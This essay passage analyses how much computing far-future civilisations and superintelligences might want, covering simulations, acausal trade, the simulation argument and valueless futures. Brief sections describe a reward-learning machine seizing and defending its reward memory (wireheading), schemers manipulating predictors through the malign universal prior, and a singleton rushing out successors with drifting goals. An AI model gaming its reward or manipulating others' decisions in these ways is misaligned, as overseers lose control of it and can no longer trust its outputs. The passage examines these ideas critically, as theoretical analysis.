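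Tomasik expects science to require enormous simulations. A superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) that wanted to know what aliens are like might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet. Scientists might also study organisms that never existed. He imagines decillions (multiples of 10³³) of simulated creatures that learn from reward and punishment and can feel pain. His scenario assumes that detailed simulations reveal things that theory and rougher models cannot, and that simulated creatures can be conscious.

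In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) also considers simulations promising for research, including on how values change and why nobody has seen aliens. He warns against assuming that superintelligent systems will make large research simulations unnecessary before anyone can run them. His warning is mainly about the near future, but a civilisation that has been doing science for a billion years might have learned the general lessons long ago.

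Surveys of simulated worlds also have diminishing returns. If researchers simulate a million planets to find out what fraction develop intelligent life, the typical sampling error will be at most 0.05 percentage points. Reducing that error tenfold takes a hundred times as many planets, and few decisions would depend on the extra precision.

### Forecasting hazards

Bradbury's case for huge computers was based on foresight. In his reply to Hanson, Bradbury said that the fundamental question was at what point predictive computing overcomes chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ is the rate of growth, the forecast fails after a time

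t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Errors in forecasts of the positions of the Solar System's inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years, so each extra decimal digit in the measurements extends the forecast by only about ten million years. Even if astronomers could measure the planets' positions to within the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the error would be as large as the orbits in less than 500 million years, however much computing went into the forecast.

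A civilisation that can move planets would find it easier to check the orbits regularly and make a small correction when one starts to drift. It needs to predict only far enough ahead to act in time. The same is true of many slow hazards, such as an approaching star or a sun growing hotter. Sudden hazards require more foresight, but good detectors may help more than a larger computer.

A civilisation's ability to forecast itself is also limited. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that a computer simulating its whole world will always run slower than that world, because it has to simulate everything else in the world as well as itself. It can therefore never read its own next action from the simulation in advance. To forecast its own future, a civilisation has to use simplified models, however much computing power it has.

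### Planning and simulated battles

A planner can simulate many sequences of moves and pick the first move of the best one. This is called tree search because each choice branches into further choices. With ten options at every step, there are 10ᵈ sequences of d steps to consider. Monte Carlo tree search reduces the work by sampling some sequences, partly at random, and spending more time on those that turn out well.

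Tomasik suggests that warring machines might use a much improved version of tree search to simulate huge numbers of possible battles. The simulations would need fine detail to be accurate, and he argues that they would matter far more morally than the crude battles in a computer game. He expects better methods to replace tree search but doubts that planners will ever stop needing simulations of some sort.

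His scenario assumes that there are enemies, that fine detail affects which plan is best, and that simulated soldiers can have experiences. The assumption about detail is often false. A chess program can beat any human player without simulating the player's brain, and a general with limited computing might learn more from a million rough simulations than from one exact one. Detail matters most when the outcome depends on what particular people would decide, such as whether a garrison would surrender. A simulation is also most likely to contain something like a mind in those cases.

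Saad suggests that a society could use simulations to examine its options before choosing its long-term future. Even a peaceful singleton, with no enemies to plan against, might compute a great deal for this purpose, but it would need less computation once it had made its main choices.

### Useful programs that might suffer

The programs that do this work might have experiences. Tomasik calls small parts of a larger program "suffering subroutines" if they are useful and similar enough to the pain processes in human brains that people would consider them to be suffering. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. If such programs turn out to be the best way to solve common problems, a civilisation might run them throughout its Matrioshka brains because, as he puts it, "profit and power may take precedence over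 pity".

Suffering subroutines would arise this way only if learning from penalties were still among the most efficient methods after a civilisation had spent millions of years looking for alternatives. Working like a brain in pain, in the right respects, would also have to be enough for suffering, although a penalty in today's programs is just a number that changes other numbers. And the civilisation would have to be unaware of the suffering, not care about it, or find that the alternatives needed too many resources. Tomasik thinks suffering subroutines might arise in any advanced machine intelligence, whatever its origins. Such an intelligence would plausibly learn from mistakes, since doing so is useful to almost any agent, but it is much less clear that this learning must involve suffering.

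Saad's estimates give some idea of how uncertain this is, although they are about simulated societies, not subroutines. Assuming technological progress doesn't stop in the next century, he puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at about 60 per cent. If they do, he thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds. The chance of both is therefore roughly 24 per cent. He also expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds.

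### When more computing stops paying

Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* that even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more and more matter and energy to build better computers. He added that a million years of growth at historic rates would be far more than enough to exceed the physical limits on computing in the observable universe. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 0.001 per cent a year, the lowest rate he mentions, demand would grow only about 22,000-fold in a million years. At 0.1 per cent, it would grow about 10⁴³⁴-fold, which no universe like ours could supply. The calculation shows how soon growth would have to stop, but the claim that people would keep wanting more needs separate support.

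A simple search shows why they might not. An engineer wants to find the best setting for a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and the only method is to try every setting. Finding it to one decimal place takes about ten trials, and each extra digit takes ten times as many. If a trial takes one operation, a civilisation with a single star and 10⁶⁵ operations can reach 65 digits. If it takes over the roughly 10²⁰ stars in Bostrom's estimate, it gains only 20 more digits.

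Those digits are also worth less and less. Suppose that each one removes nine-tenths of the remaining loss from a badly set dial. The next digit then brings a tenth of the benefit but takes ten times as many operations, so the benefit per operation falls a hundredfold. The search is much easier if performance rises steadily to a single peak, because the engineer can discard part of the range after each comparison. Each extra digit then takes only a few more trials, and a tiny computer can finish the job. Either way, the engineer has little reason to take over a second star.

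A civilisation has many settings to optimise, and they may interact, so the task could keep a large computer busy for a long time. Some problems also yield nothing useful until they are completely solved. Finding a single hidden weakness in a machine that runs everything might justify a search of any size. These exceptions make it hard to say when demand for computing would level off, but they don't make demand unlimited. A singleton without rivals that had finished most of its engineering would probably need only a small share of its resources for instrumental computing.

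### Out-computing a rival

Competition changes how much is worth spending, because each side may need to be better than the others even when the improvement itself is worth nothing. Economists often model a contest by assuming that each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If n equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth V, each does best to spend V(n − 1)/n². A party with no rivals spends nothing, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten together spend 90 per cent.

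This model assumes that doubling a party's computing doubles its odds against each rival. If the odds depend instead on digits of accuracy, as in the dial example, competition uses much less computing. Two rivals competing for a prize worth 10⁸⁵ operations would then each use only about 1/750 of that number. Competition uses the most computing when even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

Some contests also favour the defender. If an attacker can break a code only by trying every key, each digit added to the key makes the attack ten times harder and adds almost no work for the defender. Quantum computers need only about the square root of the number of trials, but the defender can offset this by doubling the length of the key. A 250-digit key would be safe from an attacker with 10¹²⁰ operations, as long as the code has no hidden flaw. Rivals would therefore put more effort into looking for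 flaws than into trying keys.

Members of the Extropians list argued about how strong the pressure to compete would be. Billy Brown claimed that a civilisation that turns all available matter into useful artefacts gains a strong advantage in both economic and military competition. *Are We Homer to the Galactic Donut?* (Hanson, 1999) quotes a message in which the writer Damien Broderick replied that people could already strip their own habitat for short-term profit and mostly choose not to. Broderick's example shows that restraint is possible among people who share laws and a planet, but it is weaker evidence that civilisations sharing neither would show the same restraint.

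Tomasik reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that even a singleton, a machine in control of the Earth, might fear competition from extraterrestrials. It might then rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they fully shared its goals, and its goals could drift. It would have to weigh the risk of drift against the risk from aliens it has never seen. If it expects to meet none for billions of years, it has time to check its successors carefully.

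### Bargaining with civilisations it will never meet

One proposed use for computing that doesn't depend on physical contact is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each work out what the other would agree to and then keep their side of the deal. Suppose one civilisation wants forests to exist everywhere and another, beyond its horizon, wants music to exist everywhere. Each could set aside 1 per cent of its resources for the other's goal if it expected the other to do the same. Both would gain, because spending that last 1 per cent on their own goals would add little to what they had already achieved at home.

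To make such a deal, a civilisation must first work out who else is likely to exist and what they want, perhaps by simulating the evolution of many civilisations. It must also predict whether they would keep their side of the deal, which depends on what they predict it will do. If each tried to simulate the other in full, neither simulation would finish, so both would need a shortcut.

One shortcut is to rely on other civilisations being similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Someone playing against a near-copy of themselves can expect the copy to make the same choice. A civilisation might therefore treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar civilisations elsewhere will cooperate, without modelling any of them in detail. It would still need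 to know roughly what they value.

Whether this gives it a reason to cooperate is disputed. On the causal view of rational choice, only the effects of an action count, and nothing done here has any effect beyond the horizon. No one can check whether others have kept a bargain, either. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a post about this kind of cooperation, denies that it is a long shot, because a choice shared by many similar agents is likely to make a large difference somewhere. But the commenter accepts that similar agents may all be wrong in the same way. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggests that the general drive to acquire resources could lead machines to trade with other branches or levels of reality, but is highly unsure. Tomasik considers the related idea that humans staying at home would make other species slightly more likely to do the same, and calls it probably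 pretty weak.

If acausal trade does make sense, it gives civilisations another reason to compute. It wouldn't make their demand for computation unlimited, because beyond a certain point, a more accurate survey of what distant civilisations want would hardly change the terms of any deal.

### Searching for larger universes

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018) proposes that the resources in our universe may matter most for their effect on other universes with far more. The argument draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If so, many universes might contain simulations of ours, and some of them might have vastly more computing power. Wei Dai suggests that a superintelligence descended from humanity could spend some of its resources reasoning about these universes or searching for them by computation. It could then try to influence them,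 for example by exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs the simulation, or by appealing to the simulators' kindness or their possible desire for someone to talk to.

This search could use almost any amount of computing, because the possible gain is so large. It also depends on a long series of philosophical claims that nobody can test. Wei Dai admits that it would be very easy to make a mistake in one of them, so he cares more about improving our civilisation's philosophical competence than about starting the search.

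Wei Dai also considers whether the idea is a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. Even if the promise is very unlikely to be true, the expected reward is so large that you seem obliged to pay. He isn't sure whether the comparison holds, but says he recommends only that we get into a position to find out what is right. That is a reasonable answer for now, but it leaves open when a civilisation should stop looking. The argument also requires that value keeps growing with a universe's size. Someone who gives less weight to universes that take longer to describe, or who thinks that value has an upper limit, might have little reason to search.

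### Influencing predictions in other universes

The computer scientist Paul Christiano described an even stranger motive in a 2016 blog post. It involves the universal prior, an idealised way of making predictions. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. The probability of a string of bits x is proportional to

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

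where the sum covers every program p that prints x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that prediction with this prior, called Solomonoff induction, has attracted renewed attention as a possible help in understanding modern machine learning.

The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can get a lot of weight. Mark Xu describes a possible consequence in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some simple universes would produce intelligent beings, who could work out that their own universe is one of the programs in the prior. They could look for civilisations elsewhere that use the prior to make important decisions, simulate what those civilisations observe, and arrange for part of their own universe to print matching data. Their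 program would then predict well and keep its weight. At a crucial moment, they could change the output to push the decision in their favour.

Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe with such beings in it, and that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. Any program that fits those observations has to be long, so including a universe with schemers in it would add comparatively little to the program's length.

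The beings would have to use computing power on this that could otherwise go to something they value at home. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed, while the influence might extend to many universes. Beings with opposite aims might also cancel one another out, although he suggests they could take turns by lottery. A more basic difficulty is that the beings can't see how their universe is being read, so they have to guess which part of it supplies the predictions. A wrong guess makes the effort useless.

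*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so nobody in a universe that a computer could simulate can be using it. A civilisation that wanted a practical method of prediction would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate billions of years of cosmic history is very slow. The schemers would therefore have little influence on the methods people use. Defenders reply that studying an ideal method is still informative about its approximations. That is often true, but in this case the approximation may give little weight to the long simulations that the argument depends on.

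*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former sceptic, concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but depends on demanding conditions. The schemers' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants must have plenty of computing power and care very much about influencing other universes. The author guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

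A simpler version of the argument doesn't require a universal prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a civilisation that runs millions of short simulations of a prediction machine at the moment of an important decision. A real machine in the same situation would conclude that it is probably in one of the simulations, and would predict whatever the simulators had arranged. The simulators could therefore influence events in another universe with very little compute.

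The trick works only on a machine that reports what it will most likely observe, without considering how much depends on the answer. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one matters 10²⁰ times as much as each simulated one. The real decision then outweighs all the simulated ones by a factor of 10¹⁴, and a machine that took this into account would act as if its own decision were real. The simulators would have little reason to run the simulations if they expected other civilisations to build their machines this way.

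## What would it compute for its own sake?

Demand for computation as a means to other ends may level off once a civilisation is safe and has good tools, but demand for computation valued for its own sake may not. If a happy life on a computer is valuable, and each further life is worth as much as the one before, then the last star a civilisation settles is worth as much as the first. People who hold this view always have a use for more computation, though they still have to decide which computations are worth the most.

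### Minds and pleasure

The most common proposal is digital minds, which are people or other beings whose thoughts and experiences run on a computer. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the work of a human brain. The lowest is scaled up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers had already reproduced, and the higher ones are based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, a life of 100 years takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Bostrom's total of 10⁸⁵ operations for the reachable universe would support about 3 × 10⁵⁸ such lives, if a program can have experiences at all.

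Digital minds need not resemble people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe several ways to make one. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind quickly, and the copy wouldn't need housing or suffer from disease. With enough hardware, it might think thousands of times faster than a person and so live through thousands of years in a single year. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

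Engineered minds might also feel much more pleasure than people do. Pleasure and pain evolved because they steer behaviour. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the worst pains may therefore be more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures. A designer wouldn't have to keep that imbalance, or the boredom that reduces human enjoyment over time.

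If pleasure is the only thing that matters, a civilisation might fill the galaxy with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which Bostrom calls hedonium in *Superintelligence*. Hedonium need not contain anyone we would recognise as a person. Memory, eyesight and a personality would be worth including only if they added more pleasure than the same hardware could produce another way. The best design might be one small, blissful state repeated an enormous number of times.

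Other theories of well-being favour different designs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a good life means getting what one wants, an engineer could build a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist, or for someone to press a red button once. Some philosophers refuse to count such odd desires. On "objective list" theories, a good life must contain certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whatever the person feels about them. That would require larger minds and more varied lives than hedonium does. Engineering can determine what each design needs, but not which theory is right.

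It also matters whether identical copies of an experience add value. If they don't, a civilisation would gain nothing by repeating one blissful state and would have to make minds that differ. It would never run out of them, because minds that differed in only 300 bits could come in about 10⁹⁰ versions, more than the total number of operations in Bostrom's estimate.

### Mathematics, art and games

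A civilisation might also do mathematics that has no application. The supply is endless, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers. But computing power alone makes slow progress. Suppose a machine searches for proofs by checking every possible text in an alphabet of 100 symbols, at one operation per text. With 10⁸⁵ operations it could check all texts of up to 42 symbols, and with 10¹²⁰ only about 60. Most interesting proofs are far longer than that, so a civilisation would need mathematicians, or programs like them, with some sense of which ideas are promising. And if people value mathematics for the understanding it brings, somebody has to understand the results. Mathematics would then be one of the things digital minds do, so it would not take computers away from them.

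The same is largely true of art and games. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do every practical task better than a person. People would not need to work, and machines might even be better at bringing up their children. He suggests that life could still be worthwhile because of pleasure, rich experience, activities that people do for their own sake, and goals that they set themselves artificially, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.

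Playing a game takes far less computing than solving it. Chess has fewer than 10⁴⁶ legal positions, so a computer that used the Sun's whole output could list them all in less than a second. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, too many to list even with the largest published estimates of a civilisation's total computing. But solving a game would only spoil it for people who enjoy playing it, so the computing that goes into art and games would depend mainly on how many minds take part.

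### The simulation argument

The most discussed proposal is the ancestor simulation, which re-creates a civilisation's own past in enough detail that the people in it would be conscious, if simulated people can be. It has drawn this attention because, if civilisations run many such simulations, we may be living in one.

Bostrom's argument begins with an estimate that simulating all of human mental history would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, they have lived about 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds in total. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, this comes to between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, so his range may be about ten times too low. The difference hardly matters, because he also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. By his figures, that computer could simulate all of human mental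 history in a millionth of a second.

He assumed simulating the brains would take nearly all the computing. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, reduce distant stars to the few properties that astronomers can measure, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through an electron microscope. If something went wrong, they could edit the memories of anyone who had noticed, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again.

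The rest of the argument is about proportions. Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics allows. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

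f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1).

Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a million of those is interested, and each interested one runs 10¹² simulations. The product f_P f_I N is then 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are in simulations. Because N could be so large, f_sim will be close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is extremely small. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

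- Almost all civilisations at our level fail to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom argues that if nearly all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, we should be nearly certain that we are simulated too. In the same way, if 30 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, someone who hasn't been tested should be 30 per cent confident of carrying it. Some people object that we might live before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that if everyone with such experiences guessed that they lived that early, almost all of them would be wrong.

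The argument doesn't establish which of the three statements is true. Bostrom gives "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation and generally avoids naming a figure, although Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes a figure of about 20 per cent to Bostrom's earlier work.

### Would anyone bother?

A far-future civilisation could run ancestor simulations with little of its computing power, but it might not want to. Hardly anyone copies out a telephone directory by hand, though almost anyone could. A civilisation that has existed for a billion years may find its early history dull. If it only wants pleasure, it has more direct ways to produce it than simulating its past.

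Civilisations might also forbid ancestor simulations because the people in them would suffer. Bostrom isn't convinced that they would all reach this view, since we tend to regard the existence of humanity as a good thing. Even if they did, a few individuals with the resources and the desire could run vast numbers of simulations unless someone reliably enforced a ban. A singleton could enforce one more easily than many independent settlements could.

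A civilisation would need only a very slight interest in ancestor simulations to run one. If it can perform 10⁸⁵ operations and a simulation takes 10³⁶, one simulation would use 10⁻⁴⁹ of its computing. If most civilisations at our level go on to have that much computing, the average share spent on these simulations would have to be even smaller, which is practically zero, for real people to outnumber simulated ones. Some simulations of people like us might also be a by-product of planning or research.

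Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, used this kind of reasoning to ask how much our actions matter now compared with their effects on the far future. He measured computing in "sent-years", each equal to the amount of experience in one year of a typical human life. In a simplified version of his comparison, E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, N is now the amount that a civilisation's computers will eventually support, and F is the share of N that goes on simulating periods like ours. If exact copies of us live in those simulations, they make the same choices as we do. Someone who helps others now therefore does so in every copy and affects a total of E + FN sent-years. Someone who could improve the whole far future would affect about N. The far future then matters more by a factor of

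N / (E + FN).

If F is zero, the factor is N/E, which might be 10³⁰ or more. If F is above zero, the factor can never exceed 1/F, however large the future is. If F is one in a million, for example, the far future would matter at most a million times as much as the present. The cap would be higher if far-future experiences were more intense or easier to influence than ours, and Tomasik included a separate multiplier for this.

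His own rough calculation still favoured the far future by several orders of magnitude. He also made a version for people who judge an action only by its own effects and don't count the choices of copies as their own. They still have to allow for the chance that they are in a short simulation, with no far future to influence, and in the simplified comparison this gives the same formula. Either way, even a very small share could greatly reduce the importance of the far future relative to the present, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate F.

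### Is there enough energy?

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that we almost certainly can't be in a simulation run in a universe like ours. He uses the Bekenstein bound to estimate how many bits a simulation would need, then the Landauer limit to find the energy needed to encode them once at today's sky temperature.

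| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 10⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² joules | About half the mass-energy of a cluster of 330,000 Suns |
| The Earth in the least detail that fits experiments | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

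For the least detailed version, Vazza chose a resolution of about 10⁻²³ metres, because telescopes have detected neutrinos (particles that can pass right through the Earth) with wavelengths that short. A civilisation could find the energy to encode this version, but running it would take far too long. To follow such a neutrino, the computer must advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even if the computer were a black hole, one simulated second would take between about 1 million and 100 million years. (The paper prints 14 million years for the faster case, but its figure of 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds is 1.3 million years.)

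These estimates are weaker than they look, even for a simulated planet. The Bekenstein bound is only a maximum, and ordinary matter contains far less information. For the Earth, the bound allows about 10²⁵ bits per atomic nucleus. Vazza accepts that a simulation might need fewer bits but considers a reduction of several orders of magnitude implausible. He also assumes that the computer would use roughly the same energy at every step. That would be necessary only if it erased all its memory each time, and a reversible computer would need to erase little beyond its errors.

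The estimates also have little bearing on simulations of minds. Vazza's least detailed Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² bit updates for each simulated second, while Bostrom's upper estimate for all of human mental history is 10³⁶ operations. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that simulating the whole universe in full detail was infeasible, and his FAQ says that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation, Vazza among them, "miss the point". Physicists inside a simulation would observe neutrinos crossing the Earth only through detector readings, so the simulators would just have to make those readings plausible. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* (Edge and Brown, 2026), a commentary on Vazza's paper, explains that he calculated what it takes to simulate a physical world, while Bostrom's argument requires only experiences. Vazza (2026) replied in a short online post that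 he stood by his view.

Vazza had already conceded that his limits don't rule out simulating a single brain. But he argues that people who share a world need a consistent model of it, which soon becomes too demanding once they do experiments. Consistency is a real difficulty, because if one laboratory measures a particle and another later checks the result, the simulators must have either calculated the physics or kept track of what they made up. Bostrom himself says the simulators might have to simulate every logic gate in our computers, because we can check the results. His estimate of 10³⁶ operations doesn't include this work.

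Even if keeping the simulated world consistent took a trillion times as much computing as simulating the brains, the total would be 10⁴⁸ operations, which Bostrom's planet-sized computer could do in 12 days. Vazza hasn't shown that consistency would need much more than this. A simulation with invented measurements and edited memories would be poor evidence about the past, which matters to a historian but much less to someone who only wants the simulated people to exist.

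*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues from logic instead of energy that no computer could simulate our universe completely, because a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that such truths limit what we can know about the universe, and that a computer may be able to run a process even if nobody can prove everything about it. Ruling out a simulation would require showing that some natural process does something no ordinary computer can compute, and there is no evidence that any does. Like the energy objection, the logical one concerns simulating a complete universe, which the simulators don't need to do.

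### One best use, or many?

Even an unpopular project might get a small share of a civilisation's resources if people kept disagreeing about how best to use them and divided them up. If everyone eventually agreed on the best use, other uses might get nothing. This matters for the simulation argument because, as Bostrom notes, almost all advanced civilisations could avoid running ancestor simulations only if they developed in strikingly similar ways.

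What a civilisation computes for its own sake also affects how good the future could be. In the Forethought paper *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcomes. For example, someone who cares only about total pleasure, and believes that hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) yields a million times as much per joule as ordinary happy lives, must conclude that a galaxy full of ordinary happy people achieves a millionth of its possible value. Less unusual values can have a similar effect. If the value of a future is the product of ten factors, such as freedom, happiness and population, and each reaches 80 per cent of its best level, the result is only 11 per cent of the maximum.

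People might still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The same could happen with values if most people came to agree on the right ones and were motivated to act on them. In a summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill asks how likely this is, and whether groups that still disagreed could get close to the best future through compromise and trade. He thinks we are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default.

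How well trade works depends on what the groups want. Suppose one group wants as much pleasure as possible, while another wants a few thousand worlds of people living much as we do. The second group needs only a tiny fraction of the stars, so both can get nearly everything they want. But if both want as much as possible of different things, and each considers the other's project worthless, an equal split gives each only half. They might do better with a compromise, such as minds that are very happy and very good at mathematics. If each group thought these minds 90 per cent as valuable as its own ideal, both would prefer filling every star system with them to dividing the stars.

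Lasting disagreement seems more likely than full agreement. People who reflect for a long time can correct factual mistakes and contradictions, but they may have started from different views about what matters, such as whether a copied experience counts. Agreement wouldn't prove that a civilisation had found the right answer. If minds can be copied rapidly, as Shulman and Bostrom describe, a group could outnumber everyone else by making more minds that share its views. A singleton could also impose one use of resources without persuading anybody.

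Some replies question whether the best possible future is the right standard. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best achievable value could still be far better than today's world, with real joy and freedom. Another reply is that nobody knows what the best future is, so a society should get better at noticing and correcting mistakes instead of heading for a fixed destination. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill similarly recommends aiming first for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future.

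If a civilisation divides its resources, a very small group could run ancestor simulations. A group that controlled one of the roughly 10²⁰ stars in Bostrom's estimate would have about 10⁶⁵ operations, enough to simulate human mental history 10²⁹ times. Anyone who objected to the suffering in those simulations would have to buy the group out or stop it by force.

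## In which futures is nothing of interest computed?

A civilisation could control every star within its reach and still compute nothing that anyone would care about. It might compute very little, compute a great deal that is trivial or repetitive, or run intricate computations that benefit no one. These failures have different causes, and one can occur without the others. For example, an economy of unconscious machines might discover brilliant mathematics without benefiting anyone, while ten people could live happily on an island and compute almost nothing by cosmic standards.

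### Little computing at all

Extinction is the simplest case. Bostrom explains why life's survival on Earth for billions of years is weak evidence that it is hard to destroy. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it starts, before intelligence evolved, the thinkers on the remaining planets would all look back on an unbroken record of survival like ours. Extinction leads to little computing only if nothing takes the extinct species' place. Its machines might keep running without it, or another civilisation might arrive and use its stars.

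A civilisation might also choose to stay small. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) quotes astronomers who expected this. Michael Papagiannis argued that the distances between stars limit growth, so only civilisations that replace material growth with non-material goals will survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations soon destroy themselves with their own weapons, and that the survivors are the least likely to build empires. They added that this peacefulness must extend, with very high precision, to every state and individual.

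That condition is hard to meet for long. Suppose a civilisation consists of 1,000 independent communities, each with a one-in-a-million chance per century of launching a self-copying probe. The chance that none launches one in 100,000 years is 37 per cent. Over a million years, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. Even peaceful communities might launch one, because settling an empty star system harms nobody.

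A restrained civilisation could still be a good one. If ten billion people lived on one planet at any time for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ lives of a hundred years each. Their brains would perform about 3 × 10⁴³ operations in total, by Bostrom's highest estimate for a brain, which is less than one part in 10⁴¹ of what he thinks the reachable universe could support.

A singleton could also gather resources and never use them, unlike an aestivating civilisation, which plans to wake up and use what it has saved. It might hold them in reserve for fear of attack. If the chance of an attack is one in a million in every century, the reason for keeping a reserve is as good in the billionth century as in the first. Deadlock could have the same result. If 100 factions each hold a veto, and each has an even chance of accepting any given proposal for using the stars, only about one proposal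 in 10³⁰ will pass.

Fear of theft is a poor reason for a civilisation to hoard resources. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could burn its stores rather than let an invader take them, so an invader who wanted only resources would gain nothing. A civilisation that had already used its resources would also have nothing to steal.

### Seizing the reward

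If a machine that learns from rewards comes to pursue the reward number itself, it can do best by taking control of the memory that stores the number. People call this "wireheading", after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre.

If the number is stored in 64 bits, it can't exceed about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the machine can write in that maximum in a single step. What it does next depends on its goal. If the goal is only to maximise the number at this moment, the machine has no reason to do anything more. If the goal is to keep the number at the maximum for as long as possible, it has to protect the memory. If the goal is to reach the highest number it can, it has a reason to add memory, because every extra bit doubles the maximum. A supercluster could hold about 10⁶⁹ well-protected bits, and a machine with this last goal would fill it with memory and set every bit to 1.

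Reward need not have this effect. People learn partly through pleasure, but many refuse drugs that would give them more of it, because they have come to care about their families or their work. A machine might likewise come to care about the things that earned it rewards rather than about the reward signal.

### Paperclips and their guards

A paperclip maximiser would have to make real paperclips, not just change a number in memory. The stars within reach hold roughly 4 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of matter, enough for 4 × 10⁵⁴ one-gram paperclips if the machine could fuse it all into iron.

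Paperclips don't compute, but a machine that turned almost everything into paperclips would also need equipment to plan, build and defend. If it kept one-millionth of its matter for this, the equipment would have as much mass as 20,000 galaxies of 100 billion Suns each. A future made almost entirely of paperclips could therefore still contain far more computing than has been done in all of history.

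That computing might also be varied. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like the Milky Way, so news of an attack on the edge would reach a central computer too late for it to help. The machine would need capable decision-makers throughout its territory, and each would have to learn about its own surroundings. They might be diverse individuals, even though they all served the goal of making paperclips. Whether this would make the future worthwhile depends on what their lives would be like. They might enjoy solving problems, feel constant anxiety, or feel nothing.

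The machine's need for rich science and defence would probably decline. It might learn the basic laws of nature fairly early, and once cosmic expansion has isolated its group of galaxies, after about 10¹¹ years, no outsider could reach it. The remaining threats would be internal, such as errors, disloyal subordinates, or new life on a neglected planet. Turning every planet into paperclips could remove the threat from new life.

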